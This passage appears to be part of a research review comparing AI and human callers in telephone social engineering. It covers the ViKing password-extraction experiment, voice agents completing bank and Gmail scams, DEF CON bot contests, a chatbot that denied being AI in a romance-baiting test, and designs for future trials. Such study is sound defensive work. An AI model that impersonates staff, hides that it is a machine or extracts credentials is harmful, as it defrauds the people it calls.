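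The target's job also affects whether a caller reaches anyone. Customer service representatives have to take calls and try to solve the problem, so all 50 SIM-swap calls reached someone, while retired people can ignore the telephone. This explains much of the difference between the carriers and the older adults, which shrinks when people who didn't answer are excluded. The success rates of 45% at the two smaller carriers and 51% among older adults who answered are statistically indistinguishable, although the standard for success was far stricter at the carriers.

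People in the same position also differ in how easily they are deceived, though researchers disagree about which traits matter. Michael Workman's 2008 study of phishing and pretext calls, *Wisecrackers*, linked falling for them to traits such as trust and obedience to authority. Yu and colleagues also measured trust, but found no meaningful difference between the people who converted and those who were sceptical or never answered. The clearest difference they found was in scam awareness, which was lowest among those who converted. That difference remained when they excluded participants with dementia, but the differences in financial literacy and general cognition became too small to be conclusive. Workman studied employees, and deference to a superior may matter more in an office than in a retirement home.

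None of these explanations accounts for the IRS results. The employer, the request and the kind of staff stayed roughly the same, yet the rates were 71%, 35% and 60%. If the true rate had been constant, results from samples of 100 people would typically vary by about 5 percentage points around the average, but these three have a standard deviation of 18 points. Something else changed between the tests. The awareness week, the choice of employees and the skill of the callers could each have contributed. For example, a contractor helped with the 2001 test, while the 2004 test was done from TIGTA's own office in California.

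Because success rates vary this much within one organisation, a human success rate from a different organisation is a poor baseline for judging an AI caller. If an AI agent rang IRS staff today and persuaded 50% of them, its success rate would be higher than that of the human callers in 2004 and lower than in 2001 and 2007, but none of these comparisons would show whether the AI or the humans were more persuasive.

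### What a usable human baseline would require

A useful test would have human and AI callers ring the same organisation in the same weeks, with the same story and the same request. The researchers would randomly assign each telephone number to a human or an AI caller. They would define success in advance as an observable result, such as a completed password change on a dummy account, and would count how often staff reported the call to the security team as well as how often they complied.

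They should also calculate success as a share of everyone who picks up, not just those who stay on the line. If the displayed number and the time of day are the same for both groups, the caller's voice or manner cannot affect whether a person answers.

The test would need to be larger than most of those in the table. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

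$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. If human callers succeed with 50% of those who answer and the AI agent with 40%, this comes to about 385 people in each group. In the Chicago study 29% of people answered within two attempts, and at that rate the researchers would have to try about 1,330 numbers per group. Groups of 100, the size that TIGTA used, can reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points.

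Calls by the same person are not independent, so the human group has to be larger still. If $m$ is the number of calls per caller and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from who is calling, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If ten callers split the 385 calls and $\rho$ is 0.02, a modest value invented for this example, the factor is 1.75 and the human group needs to call about 670 people. Splitting the original 385 calls among forty callers would cut the factor to about 1.2.

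What the test measures depends on who those callers are. Comparing an AI agent with research assistants reading a script, like those in the SIM-swap test, would show whether it can replace cheap labour, while comparing it with specialists such as Carruthers would show whether it can replace the people who get into large companies. A careful study would include both groups and report them separately. Its success rates would still apply only to the employer and story tested, but the gap between human and AI callers might generalise better than the rates. Repeating the study at a second employer would test that.

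## What AI callers have achieved in tests without a human comparison

In the most detailed test of an AI caller working alone, the software obtained protected information from 124 of 240 people, or 52%. These people were paid volunteers playing a role, and the information was invented. Other researchers have played the victim themselves or tested the software without calling anyone. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025, AI agents telephoned employees of real companies. At least one employee followed an instruction that could have let an attacker into the company's network, but two published accounts of the event omit the number of calls.

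### The ViKing experiment

Figueiredo and colleagues introduced the voice agent ViKing in 2024. *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that work, gives the full results. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies.

Each participant played a secretary at an invented company, Innovatech Solutions. A web page gave them public facts, such as the company's address and opening hours, along with protected information, which included managers' direct telephone numbers and the secretary's own password and Social Security number. Participants then took three calls from ViKing in random order. In two of them, ViKing played a harmless caller, either a courier with a parcel to deliver or a businessperson interested in a partnership. In the third, it tried to get protected information by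 posing as the head of a partner firm who needed the chief executive's direct number, an IT support specialist who needed the password, or a human resources employee who needed the Social Security number. Participants did not know that the callers were software or that any of them had bad intentions.

ViKing was a chained agent whose language model was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, released in late 2023. In early trials the agent pressed people for too long, so the researchers made it end the call politely once it had the information or the person seemed unwilling to give it.

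The team ran the experiment four times, each time with 60 new participants and a stronger warning. They told the first group only to act professionally. The second group also learned that secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers, and the third saw examples of such information, including passwords and direct numbers. The fourth watched a video explaining that attackers had already targeted Innovatech by telephone. The researchers read the transcripts and counted a success only if the participant had given the protected information.

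### What participants disclosed

| Strongest warning given | Disclosed | Refused | Deferred | Other | Disclosure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 77% | 65–86% |
| Don't give strangers confidential information | 35 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 58% | 46–70% |
| Examples of confidential information | 23 | 25 | 11 | 1 | 38% | 27–51% |
| Video about attacks on the company | 20 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 33% | 23–46% |

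The "other" column includes four software faults and three participants who deliberately gave false information. The overall 52% is an average across four warning levels that the researchers chose, so it doesn't describe any particular kind of workplace. The rate under the strongest warning is probably the most useful to an employer whose staff have had some training.

After the general warning, people mostly put the caller off. Outright refusals became common only when participants saw examples of what to protect, rising from 5 to 25. The examples made the most difference for the chief executive's number, which 17 of 20 people gave away after the general warning and 8 of 20 after seeing the examples. Many people may not have realised that a telephone number was confidential. The video made little further difference. Disclosures fell from 23 to 20, which could easily be due to chance.

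The 48 people who deferred are hard to classify. The paper says they started a callback procedure, but they did not call a number already on file. They said they lacked the authority to help, then offered to transfer the call or suggested an e-mail to the company's general address, and ViKing hung up. A more persistent caller could have accepted the transfer and told a colleague the same story. But in a real company, the delay would also have given someone time to check.

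The warnings also led some participants in the later groups to refuse to give the harmless callers public financial details, or to send those callers to another employee.

### Where the calls went wrong

ViKing was often slow. Its average delay was more than 2.1 seconds in a quarter of the calls, and just over half of the participants reported occasional or frequent lags. It also interrupted people, because it treated a short gap in their speech as the end of their turn. One participant complained that it started talking whenever they paused to look something up. Its spoken replies averaged more than 15 seconds in about half the calls.

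People tend to spell out passwords a few characters at a time, and ViKing sometimes took the first few as the whole answer and asked again. This happened in only 45 of the 720 calls, 15 of them malicious, but password calls in which it happened were significantly less likely to succeed.

ViKing also made things up. When one participant asked for the chief executive's name, it answered "Jonathan Smith" and described meetings that never happened, and the participant ended the call. Figueiredo and colleagues regard such improvisation as mostly a strength. An invented name or e-mail address may well satisfy someone who cannot check it, but inventing details is a serious weakness against someone who knows the answer. In other calls, ViKing introduced itself by the participant's own name, asked for the wrong person's number, or read out a placeholder instead of the chief executive's name.

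Longer calls succeeded less often. Malicious calls averaged 109 seconds overall and successful ones 92, so unsuccessful ones averaged about 127. In the team's statistical model, the odds of success roughly halved with every extra 30 seconds. The researchers suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice the deception. But ViKing hung up as soon as it had the information, so calls lasted longer when participants were reluctant to give it. The pattern could therefore appear even if nobody became more suspicious during the call.

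### Recognising the AI did not stop people complying

After the calls, the researchers told participants that the callers had been software and asked when they had begun to suspect it. Fifty-six percent said immediately, 26% said after a few exchanges, and only 4% said they had never suspected it.

These answers probably overstate how many people noticed, because people easily remember having been suspicious once they know the truth. In a questionnaire before the reveal, only 30% described the caller's voice or manner as unusual, while half found the conversation mostly or completely natural. All three callers were software, so the study could not measure how often people mistake a human for a machine. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* heard both human and AI voices and did worse than chance at telling them apart.

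If participants remembered correctly, however, suspecting an AI often did not stop them from disclosing the information. About 197 people said they had suspected one early in the conversation, but only 116 withheld the information, so at least 81 must have suspected an AI and still given the information.

Wintermeyer's *Vishing* describes a similar result from live calls by people at DEF CON's 2025 telephone contest, where the judges asked contestants to imitate a bot and say at the start that the call was automated. This worked surprisingly well. Many of the people who answered asked no critical questions, and some helped the supposed machine with commands such as "Please repeat". Companies use automated calls for ordinary business, so employees may see nothing wrong with answering one. Teaching them to recognise an AI voice would help only if they also had a reason to refuse it.

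### How far the role play can be trusted

As in other role-play studies, the volunteers lost nothing by giving the information away, and in this study their job was also to help callers. The first group had no instruction to keep anything secret, so a participant could reasonably think it was right to give a partner company the chief executive's number. The 77% rate therefore partly measures how well people followed the instruction to be professional.

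Participants' behaviour in the study could differ from their behaviour at work. One participant said the IT company they worked for never gives out its chief executive's direct number by telephone. They were unsure about giving out the direct number of Innovatech's chief executive, but did so anyway.

Other features of the study could have lowered the rate. All participants had agreed to join research that might involve deception, so some may have been expecting a trick. The fourth group watched a video about telephone attacks just before the calls, whereas an employee may have had security training months ago.

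Dropout may also have affected the results. Of the 1,099 people who signed up, 781 left without submitting their answers. Based on the researchers' logs, many appear to have opened several studies at once to reserve a place, which would not affect the results much. But participants also had to provide a real telephone number and agree to take calls, which may have put off the more cautious ones. If so, those who remained were easier to deceive than those who left.

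The researchers also excluded 20 people who let the calls go to an answering machine and 19 whose sessions had technical problems. For a criminal, both would be failures. Counting the technical problems as failures would reduce the overall rate from 52% to 48%, and counting the answering machines too would reduce it to 44%.

ViKing's disclosure rates, from 33% to 77%, are close to the 35% to 71% that human callers achieved at the US tax agency. This is only weak evidence that ViKing was as good as those callers, because the tax agency's employees were doing their real jobs and changing real passwords. In a small but more direct comparison in the paper's appendix, ViKing succeeded in 8 of 20 calls and a professional human caller succeeded in 10 of 20.

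### Agents that carry out the theft

After obtaining a password, a fraudulent caller may still have to log in while the victim is on the line, ask for the security code that the bank has just sent, and move the money. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an AI agent could do all this. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could hold a spoken conversation, gave it control of a web browser, and had it attempt five kinds of scam, five times each.

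The researchers played a "credulous" victim themselves and did not try to test whether the agent could persuade anyone. The agent completed 9 of the 25 scams, or 36%. It did best at stealing Gmail logins, with three successes in five attempts, and worst at bank transfers and a gift-card scam, with one success each. The tests used real websites, and the successful bank transfer moved real money. That scam took 26 browser actions and about three minutes, including several steps the agent got wrong and had to repeat.

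For many of the scams, most of the failures came from mishearing. In the Gmail test, for example, the agent sometimes wrote down the username or password incorrectly but did everything else right. On the bank's website, the complicated pages led the agent to make navigation mistakes. With only 25 attempts, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 20% to 55%, and five attempts at each scam are too few to tell whether one is harder than another.

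The 36% rate is the share of thefts that the agent completed when the victim did everything it asked. A criminal also needs a victim who cooperates:

$$P(\text{theft}) = P(\text{victim cooperates}) \times P(\text{agent finishes} \mid \text{victim cooperates})$$

ViKing's experiment gives a rough estimate of the first factor, and Fang's gives one of the second. Multiplying ViKing's 33% under the strongest warning by Fang's 36% gives about 12%. This is only an illustration, since the two systems and their requests differed, but it shows why neither rate alone measures how often a whole fraud would succeed.

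The study involved no human fraudsters and did not compare the AI agent with anyone, and the only people the agent spoke to were knowingly cooperating. Even so, the headline of Frank on Fraud's *They're Alive*, a blog post about the study, claims that AI scam bots "Beat Human Fraudsters".

### Tests that called nobody

Some research on AI callers has involved no telephone calls. *ScamAgents* (2025) used simulated victims. *Social Engineering with AI* (2025), from St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences in Austria, describes three experiments modelled on a fraud in Hong Kong, in which a finance worker sent criminals 25 million dollars after a video call with faked colleagues. One experiment concerned phishing e-mails. The other two are relevant to telephone calls, but neither included one.

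For the voice experiment, the researchers cloned the voice of a real chief executive and compared it with the original using audio software. One program gave a match of 64.5%. The researchers considered this fairly high because the same program gives 63.7% for two recordings of one song that start at different points. But they did not report a score for two different men's voices, so it is hard to judge how close a match 64.5% is. They also concluded that the human ear could barely distinguish the clone from the original, although they did not test this with listeners.

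The last experiment used a text chatbot that posed as customer support and tried to collect account details. The paper reproduces one conversation, in which the researchers wrote the user's lines. When the user would not describe recent transactions, the bot asked for part of a telephone number, and when that failed too, it asked for the answer to a security question, which the user gave. This shows that a chatbot can keep to a false story and change its request when a user refuses. It cannot show how many real customers would have answered, and the test did not involve speech.

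### Live calls to real companies

DEF CON held its first "Battle of the Bots" for telephone calls in August 2025. Five teams built AI agents and had them call employees of companies the organisers had assigned. The operators sat in soundproof booths and could not speak during the calls, but they could still manage their software and so make some of the decisions. The winning team, from the security firm DirectDefense, had built a control panel for switching between three AI personalities.

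The winning agent persuaded an employee to visit a test web page and read back an error code. In a real attack, the page could have installed malicious software. This result matters because the employee did not know it was a test and took a real risk, which none of ViKing's participants did.

The result does not show how often such calls work, because DirectDefense does not report how many people its agent called or how many refused. The judges also gave credit for technical innovation and creativity, so a team could not win on persuasion alone. DirectDefense sells security testing, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

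Wintermeyer, who watched the contest, gives a more mixed account. The main problem was that the agents often took several seconds to reply. Some teams had their agent apologise at the start for a poor connection so that the pauses would seem normal. One agent insulted the person it had called, and others kept asking the same question. Wintermeyer was still impressed by the method's potential.

DirectDefense says its agent replied in under 0.8 seconds. Both accounts may be right, since the teams used different software. The 0.8-second figure may also leave out part of the wait, as GPT-Live's own timestamps did in the freight-rate test by Popoca Moran and colleagues.

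The contest rules probably held the agents back. For instance, they banned imitations of real chief executives' voices, which criminals could use. But specialists also prepared the agents for particular companies and watched every call, which a criminal running thousands of calls could not do.

### What newer voice models change

These results come from older software. ViKing's language model is about three years old, and the winning team at DEF CON used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer systems that process sound directly have reduced some of the faults. In the freight-rate test, GPT-Live misheard far fewer sums of money than agents built like ViKing and did not mistake an "ok" for consent, though its delays were only slightly shorter.

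Better speech recognition would have made little difference to ViKing's success rate. Trouble with spelling affected 15 of its 240 malicious calls. Even if all 15 had failed and a newer model had made every one succeed, the rate would have risen only from 52% to 58%. Of the 116 people who did not disclose the information, 109 had refused or deferred, and only a more persuasive caller or a better story could have changed their response.

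Better voice technology would probably have helped the agent built by Fang and colleagues much more, because its victims were already cooperating and mishearing caused many of its failures. These advances may therefore have helped criminals more in finishing a fraud than in persuading a wary person. The researchers also expected later agents to benefit from better underlying models and easier ways of operating websites.

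Some of ViKing's mistakes came from missing information rather than its voice. For example, it invented the chief executive's name because nobody had given it the real one. A newer agent could look up a public fact like that before calling, but it would still have to guess or avoid the question if an employee asked about something known only inside the company.

### What these tests leave unmeasured

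ViKing's rates apply to people who had agreed to answer the telephone. If it reached 29% of the people it called, as the caller in the Chicago study of older adults did, and persuaded 33% of those, it would succeed with about 10% overall. Many of those who answered would probably hang up before hearing the request, which would lower that figure. The figure for companies could be higher, because an office switchboard would be easier to reach.

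The participants also worked alone, so they could not warn a colleague or report a call to a security team, as a few employees at the tax agency did. The study therefore cannot show whether a company is more likely to stop a large AI campaign after its first few calls or to miss it entirely.

A caller's success also depends on what it asks for. ViKing asked for information that was already on the participant's screen. The attackers behind several large breaches asked a help desk to reset a password. An employee has to act on that request and, in a well-run company, check the caller's identity first. Fang's agent took many actions itself, but its victim never objected. At DEF CON an employee did act on an AI caller's request, but we don't know how many others refused, so we cannot tell whether that employee was typical or unusually trusting.

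## AI and human callers compared directly

In a large survey, AI callers received about the same ratings as human callers, and in a contest of live calls they narrowly lost to people. In debt collection, they did much worse than people in one pair of experiments and much better in parts of another. The tests in which both AI and people made live, deceptive calls were too small to show which was better.

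### A survey of 4,100 listeners

Heiding and colleagues recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet, and randomly assigned each to one of 37 conditions. Some conditions used an ordinary call, and the rest used one of five scam stories. Participants said whether they would comply and rated the caller's persuasiveness and trustworthiness on five-point scales. The AI voices came from six systems: Llama Full Duplex, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Gemini, Sesame, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. The researchers also recorded human voices for comparison.

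The overall compliance rate was 16.5%, but rates varied widely between stories. The researchers report the differences as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The table follows the researchers in counting both "yes" and "unsure" as compliance.

| Story | Odds of compliance relative to the MasterCard story | Rate with a particular voice |
|---|---|---|
| MasterCard account | 1 | |
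| Gmail account | No significant difference | |
| Request for a donation | About 3 | 32.6% (human) |
| Police and a grandmother | 3.1 | 24.1% (human) |
| Sister in distress | 5.33 | 36.1% (AI clone) |

The 36.1% for the cloned sister is the highest rate in the study, but it doesn't show that AI outperformed people, because the human voices were used with different stories. Listeners may have been more willing to help a sister than to give to a stranger's cause, whether the voice was human or AI.

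A rough comparison using the donation story suggests that the human voice may have done better than the typical AI voice, but the gap could be due to chance. The human voice reached 32.6%, compared with about 24% for the story as a whole, in which five of the voices were AI. The 24% comes from converting the 36.1% rate to odds of 0.565, dividing by 5.33 to get the odds for the MasterCard story (a rate of about 10%), and tripling those odds. If the researchers divided participants evenly, only about 110 people judged each version. The 95% interval for the human voice would then run from 25% to 42%, and the 24% is uncertain too.

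With groups of 110, the survey could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more between two voices telling the same story. An AI voice could therefore have been noticeably better or worse than a person without the compliance rates showing it. The evidence for parity comes more from the ratings, where the best AI voices, especially Sesame, scored about as well as the human ones. Ratings on a five-point scale can reveal smaller differences than yes-or-no answers, but they measure what listeners thought of a caller, not whether they would comply.

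Counting "unsure" answers as compliance also weakens the comparison. Suppose 25% of listeners say "yes" to one voice and 5% are unsure, while 5% say "yes" to another and 25% are unsure. Both voices have a compliance rate of 30%, but the first would be far more useful to a criminal. A live caller might also persuade many of the unsure listeners, which a recording cannot do.

Four of the eight researchers on the Heiding study work at Meta, which makes Llama Full Duplex. But listeners rated Sesame as significantly more humanlike than Llama Full Duplex.

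### Live calls by people and software

The 2024 John Henry Competition at DEF CON did include live conversation. Perry Carpenter and Lisa Flynn's bot and a human team each had 22 minutes to telephone companies and collect information. The bot achieved 17 objectives and the people achieved 12, according to Carpenter, but the people's objectives were worth more. The people won by 1,500 points to 1,450, a margin of less than the bot's average score per objective.

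The bot completed more objectives and the human team scored more points, but neither lead is good evidence of greater skill. If each of the 29 objectives were equally likely to go to either side, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 12 would occur about 46% of the time. The uncertainty is greater than this figure suggests, because one helpful employee could supply several objectives in a single call. Carpenter doesn't report how many calls each side made or how many people refused, so the contest gives no compliance rate for either side.

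The rules also limited what the contest could test. McKay reports that, besides requests for passwords, they banned impersonations of the police and stories that relied on fear. The ban on fear excluded stories like the one about a sister in distress, which was the most effective in the survey.

The human team, JC and Stephanie Carruthers, had not competed in the booth for almost 11 years. They are experienced professionals, so the narrow result suggests that the bot was at least competent, but one pair cannot represent skilled human callers in general.

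Like Carpenter, other contestants had a commercial interest in the subject. JC Carruthers is president of the security firm Snowfensive, and Stephanie Carruthers's employer, IBM, also sells security services. IBM's *John Henry vs. the chatbot* is a podcast episode about the contest. A close finish was good publicity for both sides, but none of this suggests that anyone influenced the result. Carpenter and Stephanie Carruthers were later two of the three judges at the all-AI Battle of the Bots, according to DirectDefense.

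In a small test in the appendix of the ViKing paper, people complied in 8 of 20 calls from ViKing and 10 of 20 from a human professional. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 19 percentage points in ViKing's favour to 37 points in the human's, so either caller could have been much better. The test also used only one human, and another professional might have done better or worse.

### Collecting real debts

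Companies that use both AI and people to telephone customers can run much larger tests. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender whose callers press borrowers for overdue payments. The data cover more than 22 million cases that began between April 2021 and late 2022. The lender's AI could understand speech, but it followed a script, sorted most replies into seven categories and spoke in a voice that people easily recognised as synthetic.

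In one experiment, the company took a random 10% of the larger debts owed by people who were late for the second time. AI called half of these borrowers from day two to day five after the due date, and then human callers took over. Human callers handled the other half from the beginning. By day five, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of the overdue money.

The gap shrank quickly once human callers took over, to 2 points on day 10 and 0.8 points on day 30, but it barely narrowed over the next 11 months. In each of the following 12 months, borrowers whom the AI had called first were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to pay late. An unpersuasive call seems to have made these borrowers slightly less cooperative long afterwards.

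The researchers also used a company rule to compare debts left with the AI to debts passed on to people. The AI kept nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay, and people took over larger debts by the sixth day. Borrowers just above and just below that limit should otherwise be similar, so the researchers could attribute a sudden difference in repayment to the callers. The AI had collected 4 percentage points less on the second day, 9 points less after a month and 5 points less after a year. After a year, the gap was largest among borrowers with poor credit scores, who probably needed the most persuasion.

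Human callers made nearly one more call per borrower per day than the AI in the randomised experiment, which could explain part of the gap. Choi and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison using only the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter on average. The share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers also broke promises to the AI more often. The researchers suspect that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine.

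*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two randomised experiments with a loan-collection firm. The AI callers did not disclose that they were software, and the firm chose which emotions they expressed. They collected 49% to 94% more than human callers did when they were positive towards borrowers who were only slightly late and negative towards those who were repeatedly late. When the firm's instructions called for the wrong emotion, the AI callers followed them and did worse than human callers.

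The two sets of experiments are compatible if borrowers respond differently to a caller they know is a machine. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Luo and others that supports this. AI callers were as good as proficient human callers at selling an attractive loan renewal, but their success rate fell by 80% when they disclosed at the start that they were AI. But rigid scripts could also explain the Chinese lender's poor results, and neither set of experiments separates the two causes.

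Newer debt-collection software may do better, but some of the evidence comes from its sellers. Parloa's *Debt collection* (2026) reports that 66% of a client's customers committed to pay when they spoke to the company's AI agents, compared with 51% for human agents. The figures for actual payment during the conversation are closer, at 62% for AI agents and 57% for human agents.

### How honest persuasion differs from deception

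A debt collector and a fraudulent caller both want someone to do something they might rather not do. The borrower already knows about the debt and what paying it will cost, so the collector has to make paying now seem better than waiting. A fraudulent caller has to make a false story believable, and often succeeds by making it seem that the person has nothing to lose by complying. For example, an IRS employee who changed a password for someone posing as the help desk did not know they were giving anything up.

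An AI's weakness at creating a sense of obligation would therefore matter more in frauds that need the listener to feel responsible for another person, such as when the caller poses as a desperate colleague. It would matter less when the caller poses as an automated bank service, where being recognised as a machine could even make the story more convincing. Many of ViKing's targets recalled suspecting an AI early in the call and gave it the information anyway.

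The number of calls also matters. The lender could call the same person for months and mostly recover from a bad first conversation, whereas a fraudulent caller usually has one conversation to succeed before the target has time to check the caller's claims.

Some honest calls are more like fraud because the caller mainly needs to get people to talk. In a field experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire. AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. The AI evidently got applicants to say enough for recruiters to judge them. But applicants had good reason to cooperate, whereas the target of a fraud may become suspicious.

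### Comparisons in text

AI has a stronger record against people in writing, where delays need no explanation and it cannot mishear. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against 19 fundraisers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI changed people's attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the fundraisers did, and persuaded people to give 14.7p more of a £1 bonus to charity. The persuasion was honest, and donating cost people a small amount of real money. The fundraisers may have been less persuasive in writing, however, because they usually speak to people.

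*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested deception over a longer period, using romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals spend weeks building a friendship or romance and then steer the victim into a false investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were both people. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent that denied being AI if asked. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers (about 10 people) and the human with 18% (about 4).

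The difference is large, but the group is small. Because each volunteer dealt with both partners, a standard exact test depends on how many people complied with only one of them. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's.

Other differences between the partners could explain part of the result. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted with volunteers as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that experienced scammers might do better. The volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which had been more engaging. Being available and attentive for a week is an advantage in romance fraud, but it matters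 much less in a two-minute telephone call.

The evidence from phishing e-mails also favours AI or shows a tie. In Heiding's test, e-mails by AI and by human experts both had a 54% click rate, and AI e-mails that a person had helped with reached 56%. The 101 participants were split among four kinds of e-mail, with about 25 people in each group. The test could therefore reliably detect only a gap of about 40 percentage points or more, so there could be a substantial difference despite the tie. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports a newer Brigham Young University study in which AI-generated scams deceived people more often than human-written ones.

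Together, the text studies make it unlikely that unpersuasive language is the main limit on AI callers. A telephone agent built on a similar model can choose equally good words, but it also has to say them at the right moment and respond to answers it may have misheard.

### Why similar rates do not show parity

AI and human callers can also be compared across separate studies. ViKing's 33% success rate under the strongest warning is close to the 35% that auditors achieved at the IRS in 2004, and the 95% intervals are nearly the same (23% to 46% for ViKing and 26% to 45% for the auditors).

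The intervals overlap, so the data are compatible with equal rates, but they are also compatible with quite different ones. The 95% interval for the gap between these two rates runs from 14 percentage points in the AI's favour to 16 points in the humans' favour, and a gap near either end would matter to a criminal choosing between the two callers.

The choice of these two groups was also arbitrary. ViKing's researchers tested four levels of warning and the auditors ran three tests, so 12 comparisons are possible. The table shows ViKing's rate minus the human rate, in percentage points.

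| ViKing's targets | IRS, 2001 | IRS, 2004 | IRS, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to act professionally | +6 | +42 | +17 |
| Told not to give strangers confidential information | −13 | +23 | −1 |
| Shown examples of confidential information | −33 | +3 | −21 |
| Shown a video about attacks on the company | −38 | −2 | −26 |

ViKing does better than human callers in five comparisons and worse in seven. Depending on which pair of groups is compared, AI can appear much better, much worse or equal.

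Even a very large sample would not solve the main problem, which is that the two studies differ in more than the caller. The observed gap combines the effect of the caller with the effect of the setting:

$$p_{\text{AI, role-play}} - p_{\text{human, work}} = \underbrace{(p_{\text{AI, role-play}} - p_{\text{human, role-play}})}_{\text{effect of the caller}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{human, role-play}} - p_{\text{human, work}})}_{\text{effect of the setting}}$$

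In the 2004 comparison, ViKing's measured success rate was about 2 points lower than the human callers'. If people comply 20 points more often in a role-play study because they have nothing to lose, ViKing was actually about 22 points worse than the human callers. If they comply 10 points less often because they expect a trick, it was about 8 points better. We can't tell from these studies which estimate is closer to the truth.

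### A trial that could settle the question

A trial that randomly assigned employees of the same companies to AI or human callers would keep differences in setting from affecting the comparison. The human callers would need to be split into ordinary callers and specialists, because AI could match one group but not the other.

The usual sample-size calculation is designed to detect a difference, and failing to find one does not prove that two callers are equal. To test for parity, the researchers must decide in advance how small a gap they are willing to ignore. They then need the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within that margin. If both callers have a true success rate of $p$ and the margin is $\delta$, each group needs about

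$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

independent calls to have an 80% chance of establishing parity. With a success rate of 35% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this comes to 390 answered calls per group. A margin of 5 points would require about 1,560.

The human groups need more calls, because each person makes several. If 2% of the variation in results again comes from who is calling, calls by $k$ people can never be worth more than $k/0.02$ independent calls, however many each person makes. Seven specialists could provide the equivalent of at most 350, which is too few. A workable design would be:

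| Group | Callers | Answered calls per caller | Total answered calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 agent | 390 | 390 |
| Ordinary callers | 40 people | 12 | 480 |
| Specialists | 20 people | 32 | 640 |

The trial would need 1,510 answered calls. If 29% of people answered, as in the Chicago study, the researchers would have to call about 5,200 numbers. The result would apply only to the AI agent tested, so each additional agent would need another 390 calls.

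If all the callers use the same story, the trial doesn't test their skill at choosing one, which Carpenter believes decided the DEF CON contest. A second trial of the same size could let each side prepare its own story.

Warnings between colleagues would be harder to deal with. If a clumsy AI call led an employee to alert the whole company, the human callers who rang later would also do worse, and the difference between the groups would look smaller than it was. Spreading the calls over 50 companies, with about 30 answered calls at each, would limit this effect. The researchers could also finish calling each company within an hour or two.

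Real attackers face those warnings, though, so it would also be useful to know whether AI or human callers more often get into a company before someone raises the alarm. To test this, the researchers would have to assign whole companies to AI or human callers and count companies instead of calls. Detecting a difference between 60% and 40% of companies breached would take about 95 companies in each group, which would probably make this the most expensive part of the work.

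Researchers have already run live AI calls on this scale, with the 70,000 job applicants and with 4,300 American adults who debated politics with AI callers in a study described by Dolan (2026) in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*. The greater obstacle is getting permission to deceive people at work. Companies would have to agree to the test without telling their staff, and an ethics board would have to approve it. The researchers could reduce the risk to employees by using dummy accounts, explaining the test soon after the calls and never telling employers which employees complied.

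## Whether the voice or the story persuades

When a stranger calls, the story seems to matter more than the voice. In the main field test of both, changing who the caller claimed to be had a large effect, but replacing a synthetic voice with a human one had no clear effect. Listeners are also poor at telling AI voices from human ones, and much of their apparent skill comes from suspecting human voices too. The voice matters more when the listener knows it, because it is then evidence of who is calling.

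### Ten versions of a scam call

Tu and colleagues placed the 3,000 recorded calls to Arizona State University in ten versions, each sent to 300 randomly chosen work numbers. In the standard version, a synthetic male voice with an American accent said that the IRS was about to sue. The other versions changed features such as the voice, the displayed number or the claimed sender. By the researchers' preferred measure, the calls may have tricked 3.7% of the people called, with rates from 0.3% for the least successful version to 10.3% for the most successful.

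| What differed | Possibly tricked | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| University pay office or IRS | 39 of 600 or 3 of 600 | below 0.001 |
| Toll-free or Washington area code | 12 of 300 or 2 of 300 | 0.04 |
| Female or male synthetic voice | 10 of 300 or 2 of 300 | 0.10 |
| Human or synthetic voice | 6 of 300 or 2 of 300 | 0.47 |
| Threat or reward | 23 of 600 or 19 of 600 | 0.53 |
| Caller name shown or not | 31 of 300 or 21 of 300 | 0.59 |
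| American or Indian accent | 6 of 300 or 3 of 300 | 0.63 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the feature made no difference. Tu and colleagues adjusted the values upwards because running seven tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a striking result by chance. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

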